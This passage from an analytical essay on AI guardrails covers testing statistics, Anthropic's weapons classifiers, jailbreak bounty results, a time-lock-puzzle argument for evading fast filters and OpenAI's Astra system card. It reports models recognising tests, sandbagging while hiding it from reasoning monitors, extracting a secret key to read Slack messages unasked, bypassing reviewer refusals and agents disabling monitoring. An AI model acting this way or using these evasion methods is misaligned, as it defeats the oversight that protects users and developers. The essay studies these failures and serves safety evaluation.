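
### What diversity can restore

Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong and weak models overlapped much less, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority was right less often than the majority of the three strongest models on the same questions (91.5% versus 93.3%).

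A weak check that catches different failures from the others can be more useful as a guardrail than as a member of a voting panel. In a vote, several weak judges may outvote a strong one. If any guardrail can block an action by itself, adding another can't reduce what the others catch, although it will add false alarms.

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently over one that fails less. Suppose an existing filter misses 1% of dangerous requests. If a second filter also missed 1%, and half of its misses had the same cause as the first filter's, about 0.5% of dangerous requests would get past both. If the second filter instead missed 5% but failed independently of the first, only 0.05% would get past both, a tenth as many, even though that filter misses five times as many by itself.

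The safest way to get such independence is probably to use layers that work on different principles. A rule that cuts off all network access doesn't depend on interpreting text, so wording that fools a language model can't also defeat the rule. Some coupling factors would remain, since one administrator may configure both layers and an intruder may steal that administrator's password. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), guidance on self-driving vehicles, recommends diversity but warns that it can make a system more complex and give attackers more to attack. It also advises engineers not to assume independence and to use experimental data on correlated failures where possible.

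### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a developer tests a guardrail on n dangerous events and it stops every one. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of stopping all n would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The developer can say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than about 3/n.

So 300 tests without a miss support a claim of one miss in 100, and a claim of one in a million takes about three million tests. If the guardrail misses once during the tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the one-in-a-million claim takes about 4.7 million. Even the 0.05% estimate for the monitor would need 6,000 tests without a miss. That number would be enough only if the agent made a single dangerous attempt, because more attempts would require a lower miss rate.

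These tests must include the kinds of dangerous events the guardrail will face in use, in similar proportions. Writing one realistic attack might take an expert an hour, so writing three million would take 1,500 people a year. A program could generate the tests much faster, but something still has to check whether the guardrail gave the right answer. If the developer uses an AI judge with the same blind spot as the guardrail, the judge will mark some misses as successes. The developer could then record zero misses in three million tests even though the reliability claim is false.

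Testing layers separately doesn't avoid the problem. In 300 tests, the three guardrails that each miss 1%, with a tenth of their misses from a shared cause, would each miss about three events. There is about a 74% chance that the developer would never see all three miss the same event. The developer might then conclude that the layers were independent and claim a joint miss rate of one in a million, when the true rate was one in a thousand. Butler and Finelli give a similar example for aircraft in which 100 years of testing would probably not reveal that two programs sometimes fail together.

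Their main calculation is for a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 114 years.

Engineers also improve software by fixing faults as they appear, which is essentially what OpenAI did with its long-running model. Butler and Finelli used data from another program improved this way to estimate how long it would take to become reliable enough for a flight. After the first six faults were removed, the program went from failing on nearly every input to failing on fewer than one in 1,000. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program at ten inputs a second.

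Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving rare ones that take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini followed a military command system through 130 failures. Between the 40th and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

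A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards. This is difficult for AI developers, who may retrain a model or its monitor every few months. Old test results remain useful if little has changed, but there is no accepted way to calculate how much evidence they still provide.

Neither paper sets a fixed limit on what testing can show. Other writers often credit Littlewood and Strigini with a limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but in a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two deny having proposed one. The limit depends on the system and on how many tests its developers can run. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt is now more likely to be whether the simulation and the program that marks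 the answers can be trusted.

### Can proof, experience or prior belief do better?

Formal verification, or proving mathematically that a program has a property, avoids the problem of sampling because a proof covers every input. It can also limit the risk from repeated exposure. If a guardrail has a constant miss rate above zero, a miss becomes almost certain as the number of dangerous events grows. But if engineers are 99% sure that a small permission program contains no faults, the chance that it ever misses is at most 1%, however many dangerous events it encounters.

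Littlewood and Strigini call the chance that a program contains no faults its probability of perfection, and suggest using it to assess systems that pair two different kinds of component. Suppose an AI filter misses 1% of dangerous events, and a permission program behind it has a 1% chance of containing a fault. The chance that both miss any one event is at most one in 10,000. This multiplication is easier to defend than multiplying the miss rates of two AI filters, because both filters may miss the same difficult event, whereas the difficulty of an event doesn't affect whether the program contains a fault.

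The 99% is the weak point, because a proof may contain an error or describe the real system wrongly, as with the drone whose icy wing stalls early. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so there is little basis for choosing between 99% and 99.99%.

Most filters that read language can't use this method, because nobody can write an exact definition of what they should block. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that a monitor with only examples to go on can offer a statistical guarantee at best. Two probabilities matter: how likely the monitor is to be right when it is confident, and how often it will be confident about future inputs. The second matters because a monitor that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but useless.

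Operating experience answers Butler and Finelli better for AI than it did for aircraft, because a popular chatbot receives so many requests. At 10,000 dangerous requests a day, it would reach three million in 300 days. If its filter missed none of them, the company would have its evidence for a miss rate of one in a million. But the test would expose the public to any failures. If the true rate were one in 100,000, about 30 dangerous requests would get through in that time, and the company might not find out, since somebody who obtains instructions for a poison is unlikely to report the error. The company would also have to leave the model and filter unchanged for most of a year.

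A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that a new one will be safe. Suppose a company's methods have produced five safe products in a row, and a reviewer started with no opinion of those methods. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which the chance that the next product will also be safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of safe products so far. Here that is 6/7, or about 86%, assuming the new product is similar to the old ones. They also cite the Bell telephone network, whose switches reportedly met a target of at most three minutes' downtime a year before a large outage in January 1990.

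Bayesian methods let a reviewer combine all this evidence by starting with a prior belief and updating it as results arrive, but the result may depend mostly on the prior. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a guardrail is perfect and thinks there is a 10% chance that it misses one event in 10,000. After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that it is faulty falls only to 7.6%, because a faulty guardrail would probably have passed that many tests anyway. After 30,000 clean tests, it falls to about 0.6%.

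Littlewood and Strigini show how little testing alone contributes. If an observer starts with almost no opinion and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the only evidence for a guardrail is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure requires either watching it run that long or having very good reasons for confidence beforehand. A simple design and a checked proof can supply such reasons for a guardrail that stops an aircraft from stalling. They are much harder to find for a language model whose workings nobody understands.

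### When somebody chooses the events

So far, the dangerous events have been like weather, which doesn't try to find a hole in the roof. An attacker does try. The average miss rate is

average miss rate = sum of P(x) × m(x) over all dangerous events x

where P(x) is the share of dangerous events that are of type x and m(x) is the chance that the guardrail misses that type. The worst-case rate is the largest value of m(x). Testing on representative events estimates the average, but an attacker looks for the worst case.

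For example, a filter might stop every dangerous request except those in one unusual wording, which makes up one in a million of them. Its average miss rate is one in a million, and half a million randomly sampled tests would probably find no misses. Once an attacker discovers the wording, the miss rate rises to 100% for the attacker and anyone else who reads about it online and uses it, even though the filter hasn't changed.

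Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that their methods could not use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. Those methods therefore can't use tests under ordinary conditions to predict a guardrail's reliability against an attacker, who tries to make the environment as bad as possible.

The rule of three also applies to attacks. If an attacker tries different wordings and each has a chance q of getting through, about 3/q attempts give a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. That means about 300 attempts against a filter that misses 1% of attacks. Against one that misses one in 100,000, it means about 300,000, which is a lot for a person but not for a program.

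Attackers may also be able to defeat layers one at a time, so that the difficulties add up instead of multiplying. An attacker would need about three million random attempts to get past three independent layers that each miss 1%. But if the attacker can see which layer blocked a request, and can fix one part of it without spoiling the rest, each layer might take only about 300 attempts, or 900 in total.

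Defenders can limit the number of attempts. If a company closes an account after five blocked requests, an attacker facing a filter that misses 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of success with each account. Boaz Barak's point about monitoring also applies, since every failed attempt gives investigators another chance to notice the attacker. Both defences work only while the model stays on the company's servers and attackers can't easily open new accounts. Anyone who downloads a model can attack it in private as often as they like.

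Expert attackers can test a guardrail before release, but their results are hard to convert into a miss rate. If ten skilled people attack a filter for a month and fail, the developer learns that similar attackers probably need more than a month. That is useful, but it may stop being true when somebody publishes a new attack method. By contrast, a limit that holds for every input already covers the worst case. The stall clipper, for example, limits a dangerous command whether it came from an accident or an attacker.

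### When a system can recognise a test

A capable model may itself be an adversary if it can tell tests from real use. Three million tests without a failure would then be evidence only about how it behaves when it recognises a test, and would set no upper limit on how often it fails the rest of the time.

Test results are also less informative when a model recognises some of the tests. Suppose a model behaves well in all 3,000 of a developer's tests, but it recognised 90% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves in real use. Only the other 300 provide evidence about real use, so the upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is about 1% instead of 0.1%. To make this correction, the developer would need to know how many tests the model recognised. If the model is behaving so as to pass, its own report of that number would be unreliable.

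This can happen even if the model isn't cunning. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which several standard training methods together failed to remove a "backdoor", a bad behaviour that appeared only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. No number of tests without the trigger would have found it.

Like Arvan's argument about finite tests, this matters most for intrinsic controls, since a permission program can't behave better when it is being tested. Developers can test a monitor without relying on the model's honesty by telling the model to misbehave and counting how often the monitor catches it. The result will make the monitor look more reliable than it is if the model deliberately holds back, as OpenAI's Astra can, or if human testers take the model's place and are less inventive attackers.

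### Claims that the evidence can support

What a developer can reasonably claim therefore depends on what the guardrail faces, as well as on how many tests it has passed.

| Claim | What would support it | Can developers show this now? |
|---|---|---|
| It stops 99% of accidents like those tested | About 300 representative tests without a miss | Usually |
| It stops all but one in a million such accidents | About three million, correctly marked | Only if tests are cheap and easy to mark |
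| Several layers jointly miss one in a million | The same number of tests of all the layers together | Rarely |
| It never permits one exactly defined action | A proof, and checks that it matches the real system | Yes, for simple limits, with some remaining doubt |
| It will stop skilled attackers | Repeated failure by comparable attackers | Only for a given level of skill and effort |
| It will stop a model that hides its intentions | Tests that don't depend on the model's cooperation | Not for models more inventive than the testers |

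Supporters of guardrails have good evidence for the kinds of safety their aircraft examples depend on, and evidence that guardrails stop common accidents most of the time. They lack good evidence that a set of AI monitors will almost never fail against a determined attacker or a highly capable model. Nobody can yet produce a trustworthy estimate showing that the chance of failure is small, though this doesn't mean the monitors will fail.

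The regulator who receives the 0.05% estimate should therefore ask which of these claims it represents. The developer may be able to produce the tests for a claim about ordinary mistakes, but a figure for an agent that is trying to escape is mostly a judgement, and the developer should present it as one. Littlewood and Strigini write that when a requirement is stricter than the evidence can support, people can use the system with openly limited confidence in its safety, decline to use it, or accept a less strict requirement, which the two researchers regard as a social and political decision about risk that technical evidence can't settle.

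## How guardrails have failed or proved too lax

Developers can't test a guardrail enough to show that it will almost never fail, but they can measure what it stops and how much effort it takes to beat. The best filters have become much harder to beat since 2024, although experts usually still find a way through. Guardrails have also let harm through while working as designed, because their thresholds were too loose or they were given too little information.

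### Anthropic's weapons filters

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and uses filters to stop them from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Engineers wrote a "constitution" defining harmful and acceptable content, and used it to generate training examples for two filters. One filter checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's answer as it was being written. The engineers could respond to new dangers by changing the constitution and generating new examples.

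This version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which made it less practical to deploy, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their replacement works in three steps:

1. While the model writes its answer, a "probe" takes numbers that the model has already computed internally and adds them up with learned weights. A high total suggests that the exchange is harmful.
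2. If the total passes a threshold, a second filter, built from a small Claude model, reads the request and the answer together.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight, and refuses if the result is too high.

The second filter reads both the question and the answer because an answer can look harmless on its own. The probe needs very little extra computation, since the model has already done most of it. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per word fragment, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe can also be set to flag exchanges more readily, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In a month's trial on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges for that check, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

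Anthropic also had people attack a series of designs and offered rewards for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's safeguards. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (original design = 100) |
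|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A cheap filter, then a costlier one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| A probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The original design in this table is a later build with a different threshold, so its refusal rate is well below 0.38%. The design with the probe uses by far the least compute and has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence of improvement, because attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, where the original rate would have given about 19. Even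 this comparison is rough, because the filters guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the trials.

An attacker who finds one method can use it repeatedly, so these rates are not miss rates. The one vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. But experts working outside the rewards programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, against the system's immediate predecessor, a two-filter design. The experts needed automated tools and a lot of effort to find them.

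The closest figure to a catch rate comes from a separate test on about 7,000 saved exchanges with attackers. The probe alone let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, and combining it with a second filter lowered that rate. The probe's errors overlap less with the second filter's than two ordinary filters' errors do with each other, which is the kind of diversity that Dung and Mai recommend. However, these attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, so the test probably overstates how well it works.

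Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model less capable. Two attacks of the kind that had beaten the original filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find other attacks that reduce the model's ability less.

### How long experts need

Another way to measure a safeguard is by how long an expert takes to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse, by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. The same task took more than seven hours on the later system and required a new attack. The institute has still found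 a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

The institute's more recent results are similar. According to The Decoder, its researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had specified for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

Seven hours is a long time for someone who is merely curious, but not for a well-funded group. A novice would need much longer than an expert. The delay helps most when a company watches for repeated attacks, because it then has seven hours instead of 10 minutes to notice them.

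Progress has also been uneven. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that safeguards outside biology were often much easier to defeat. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted. The effort a company had put into building and testing its defences mattered most.

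In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports running several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts against four models under identical conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every field tested, and breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. It cautions that a skilled attacker would do better than these figures suggest, and that it tested only a selection of known attacks.

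Supporters of guardrails can fairly say that this gap comes from a difference in effort, because every weakness FAR.AI found has a known defence that another company already uses. Supporters of restraint can reply that an attacker needs only one weak model. Safeguards that cost $14,000 to break won't stop a group that can get the same help from a model that costs $58 to break.

The Security Institute makes the more modest claim that safeguards give people time to prepare. Developing a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, so someone will eventually offer that ability without good safeguards. Strong defences on the leading models delay this, and governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, for example by repairing software flaws that the next cheap model will be able to find. This seems a sound argument for guardrails if people do prepare, but it is much less reassuring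 about a harm that nobody can prepare for.

### Safeguards that weaken over a long conversation

Guardrails can fail even when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress work better in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. OpenAI explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

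This is a failure of an intrinsic control, like the GPT models' illegal moves in unfamiliar chess positions. It is also a bad way to fail, because someone who talks to a chatbot for hours about suicide is probably in more danger than someone who mentions it once.

ChatGPT had a second layer, a filter meant to block answers that broke the rules. OpenAI said that this filter had also let through some content it should have blocked, usually because it rated the content as less serious than it was, and that the company was adjusting its thresholds. The case falls between failure and laxity because the filter didn't work as intended but might have with a stricter threshold.

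OpenAI has since reported improvements. According to The Decoder, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standard in 91% of its tests on suicide, up from 77%, and was over 95% reliable in longer and more difficult conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by another 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. A rate above 95% can't rise by half, so the 2026 tests must have been harder or have measured something else. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

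The 2026 update also addressed risks that become apparent only across several conversations. Someone may show signs of planning violence in one conversation and ask a seemingly innocent question in another. A safeguard that checks each conversation separately can work perfectly and still not flag the question. OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In tests across several conversations, safe responses rose by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. The notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes about people in a crisis. OpenAI still calls recognizing risks that emerge slowly a difficult, long-term challenge.

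### What a weaker filter cannot catch

Better engineering might have prevented many of these failures, but some misses may be unavoidable. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* proves that for some language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model must either miss some harmful prompts or block some ordinary ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles, a kind of code, are as hard to break as cryptographers think.

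A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. Each step needs the result of the step before, so using more computers doesn't help. Suppose that a filter has one second to check each prompt, the model has 60 seconds to respond, and a puzzle takes 30 seconds to solve. Someone locks a harmful request inside the puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve it and follow the request. The filter doesn't, and without solving the puzzle it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one, so it must let both kinds through or block both. Better training wouldn't help, because the filter still wouldn't have enough time to solve the puzzle.

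This is a strong result about a rather artificial model. The proof constructs a model that solves such puzzles and obeys what it finds in them, which shows that such models can exist but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one. The paper argues that weaknesses that looked contrived have mattered before. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network.

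A company also has several possible ways around the theorem. It could use a filter as powerful as the model, though this would be expensive and the filter would itself need checking. It could limit what people may ask, because the proof relies on hiding a harmful prompt among a large variety of harmless ones, and a ticket machine with 20 fixed questions doesn't allow that variety. It could also monitor the model's internal calculations, as Anthropic's probe does, because the theorem covers only filters limited to the model's inputs and outputs. If the model has solved a hidden puzzle, the solution must be somewhere in those calculations, though nobody has proved that a probe would recognise it.

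A filter can check the answer instead of the request, since the model has opened the puzzle by then. This works when harm is easy to recognise, as with instructions for a bomb. The paper proves that it can fail when harm is hard to recognise, even if the filter has more time than the model. Its example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain kinds of client. A filter would have to work out the plan's consequences, which may become clear only after somebody carries it out.

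The theorem rules out any promise that a fast external filter will catch everything that anyone could send to any model. It doesn't establish how often a filter will miss something, and a filter subject to the theorem could still catch 99.99% of the harmful requests that people actually send. The result matters if a single miss would be a catastrophe, but it changes very little for a company that wants to stop most people from getting recipes for poison.

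### The price of a stricter threshold

The UK AI Security Institute found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, even in categories with safeguards. If nobody designed the safeguards to cover those requests, they were too lax, and the obvious remedy is to make them stricter.

That remedy has a drawback because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its developer can choose between two filter settings.

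| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | About 0.9% | About 0.1% |

The stricter setting stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 90,000 more harmless ones, or 22,500 for each harmful request stopped. If each wrong refusal wastes one minute of somebody's time, stopping one more harmful request wastes 375 hours. That would be worth it to stop a request for help with a biological weapon but not a request for an insulting poem, so one threshold can't suit every kind of harm.

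The people who made the 100,000 blocked requests know the chatbot refused them, and they can complain or switch to a competitor, but somebody who gets a harmful answer is unlikely to report it. A company that responds to its customers will therefore feel steady pressure to loosen the filter, even if nobody there wants the chatbot to be less safe.

Developers' reports show that they want their models to refuse fewer requests. Anthropic's engineers treated a refusal rate of 0.38% as a serious drawback of their first filters, and made reducing it one of the main aims of the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists fewer refusals of harmless requests, and fewer judgmental caveats, among the model's safety results. The Security Institute suggests that misuse is easier to guard against in fields with few legitimate uses, which may partly explain why safeguards against biological misuse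 are among the strongest. In computer security, defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers, so a strict filter would annoy many more people with good reasons to ask.

A better filter can both refuse fewer harmless requests and let fewer harmful ones through. Anthropic's newest system had fewer refusals and fewer known vulnerabilities than its original design. A company can also vary how strict its safeguards are from user to user. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

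Suppose the company in the example could identify a group of users who send 1% of all requests but 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If it applied the stricter setting only to them, it would miss about two harmful requests in total and block about 10,900 harmless ones. This is nearly as safe as the stricter setting and hardly more annoying than the looser one. But the innocent people in the group would face ten times as many refusals as everyone else, and the method works only if the people sending harmful requests can't open new accounts.

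A guardrail's scope can matter as much as its threshold. The system card describes a simulation in which the Security Institute gave Astra difficult computer security challenges and left internet access on, as if by accident, without saying whether Astra could use it. Astra attacked unrelated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs. No real system was at risk, and Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, so the real rates could be different. Still, the clearer instruction seems to have prevented most of the attacks. Because it didn't prevent all of them, there is good reason to disconnect the network as well.

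### Better behaviour, weaker monitoring

OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. This claim matters to both sides of the debate, so the way OpenAI measured alignment and ease of monitoring is important.

To test alignment, OpenAI took 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step, with another model simulating the results of any tools. A monitor then graded their behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at this level and Sol received 73, a difference too large to be luck, and neither received any at level 4. Minor misbehaviour was flagged in 13.6% of Astra's tasks, down from 19.5% of Sol's, although Astra searched more often for passwords and other credentials.

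One of Astra's 34 flags came after a user asked it to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages without asking permission.

The difficulty is that the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning gives less away. Some of the improvement could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. It would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra as at catching Sol to explain the whole difference. That seems unlikely, because Astra also did better in tests that look at what a model does:

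| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier in office work | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a forbidden target during a very hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often either model misbehaves in ordinary use. The last test also lets us compare training with a guardrail. When OpenAI added instructions telling the models to get a user's approval before important steps, Sol's rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. In this test at least, Astra did better without the instructions than Sol did with them, which supports OpenAI's view that alignment is the main protection.

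A more serious doubt is whether Astra behaves well because it recognises the tests. Its reasoning included remarks that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model made such a remark, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way.

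OpenAI compared monitors that read only a model's reasoning, only its actions, or everything. Under ordinary conditions, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's, mainly because it was shorter and sometimes missing, while its actions were somewhat more informative. A monitor that read everything, as OpenAI's own does, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

One likely reason is that Astra has less need to write its reasoning down. The Security Institute estimates that Astra can solve about half of the competition maths problems that take a person 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning. Sol could solve about half only when the problems took a person less than four minutes. The institute adds that Astra's result may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

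Astra can also control its reasoning much better than Sol when told to. In passages of about 1,000 word fragments, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 61% of the time, versus 16% for Sol. In another test, OpenAI told both models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Monitors still worked well when the harm was blatant. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the forbidden target, a monitor that saw both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack.

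Whether Astra is safer overall depends on how these two changes combine. Suppose, based on the flags, that Sol seriously misbehaves in 1,350 of every million tasks and Astra in 630. If a monitor misses 10% of each model's misbehaviour, 135 of Sol's cases and 63 of Astra's would go unnoticed. But if it misses 30% of Astra's, 189 would go unnoticed, and the better-behaved model would cause more hidden harm. With Sol's miss rate at 10%, the two models break even when Astra's is about 21%. OpenAI's figures don't show whether Astra's miss rate is above or below that, because the rate depends heavily on the kind of misbehaviour.

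The alignment result is good news for supporters of guardrails, because a model that misbehaves less often gives its guardrails fewer chances to fail. But it is weaker support for the guardrails themselves, since most of the improvement came from training. Supporters can find some reassurance in monitors that read actions, and in permissions and sandboxes, which don't depend on a model's reasoning. These safeguards help less against something like deliberately poor safety research, where each action looks like an honest mistake.

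Supporters of restraint can cite the decline in monitoring as an example of what they feared, a guardrail that weakens as the model gets stronger. But the stronger model also behaved better in most of these tests. Their best reply is that the tests are least convincing for a model that can recognise them, and that monitoring was supposed to compensate for this weakness. OpenAI seems to accept part of the argument. It expects that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour, and says it won't accept a decline beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to new situations.

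## How guardrails are removed, by accident and deliberately

The catch rates that developers publish apply only while the guardrails are switched on. People turn guardrails off for many reasons, some of them good, and others weaken them without noticing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its own AI agents had turned off alerts or monitoring while doing ordinary programming work.

### Guards on machines

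Factories had this problem long before AI companies did. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) investigated how often people in German industry deliberately disable machine guards, for example by bridging or removing them, which nobody had reliably estimated before. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's accident insurers, reports that guards were disabled permanently or temporarily on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, according to about 1,000 safety experts.

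The 37% figure is an informed guess, because nobody counted machines. The study's questionnaire, which DGUV has published, asked the experts to estimate what percentage of protective devices people had tampered with. The insurers' announcement applies the figure to machines, but KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) applies it to protective devices, which fits the questionnaire better. The two percentages could be quite different, because a machine may have several guards.

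A later survey gives a lower but still high figure. Between late 2019 and summer 2022, the insurers' research institute asked 840 company safety specialists about tampering, and they reported it on more than a quarter of machines. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), which describes the survey, also estimates that tampering causes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. Company managers mostly tolerated the practice.

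Workers rarely tamper with machine guards out of recklessness. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, blames most tampering on flaws in how the machine's protection was designed. Operators come to see a guard as harassment if it makes their job harder. KANBrief explains that many machines, both old and new, have no safe way to set them up, adjust them or find a fault. DGUV found that some guards have to come off before anybody can do maintenance.

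These surveys suggest that a reliability estimate should include the time a guardrail spends switched off. Let q be the fraction of dangerous events that it misses when it is on, and r the fraction that occur while it is off. Then

overall miss rate = r + (1 − r)q

Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of dangerous events while it is on, but a quarter of dangerous events happen while it is off. Overall, it misses 25.75% of them. Cutting its miss rate while on to 0.1% would reduce the overall rate only to about 25.1%, while keeping it on for all but 1% of dangerous events would reduce the overall rate to about 2%. Removal can also be a common cause of failure for several layers. If three layers jointly miss one event in a million while on, but one setting turns off all three and 1% of dangerous events happen while they are off, their joint miss rate rises to about 1%.

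The Bhopal disaster of 1984 is the most notorious example. Managers had shut down the refrigeration meant to cool the methyl isocyanate. Workers had disconnected the flare tower, which should have burned escaping gas, because a pipe needed replacing. The scrubber, which should have neutralised the gas, was on standby. Each decision may have seemed tolerable to someone who assumed the other systems would work. But neither the scrubber nor the flare was designed for such a large release, so the disaster also supports Kletz's argument for storing less of the chemical.

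### Weakened by accident

An AI company's customers can weaken a model's guardrails by accident. Many of them train a model further on their own examples, perhaps to make it write in their own company's style. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that this can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even if the examples are harmless. When they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 6% to about 32%.

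That model is long out of date, but later work suggests why the effect occurs. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) found that safety training in the models it studied mostly changed the first few words of a reply. A model that began with a refusal would usually keep refusing, but if it began differently, it might answer. Further training on harmless examples can easily change how replies begin. The researchers preserved more of the refusals by limiting how much further training could change those opening words.

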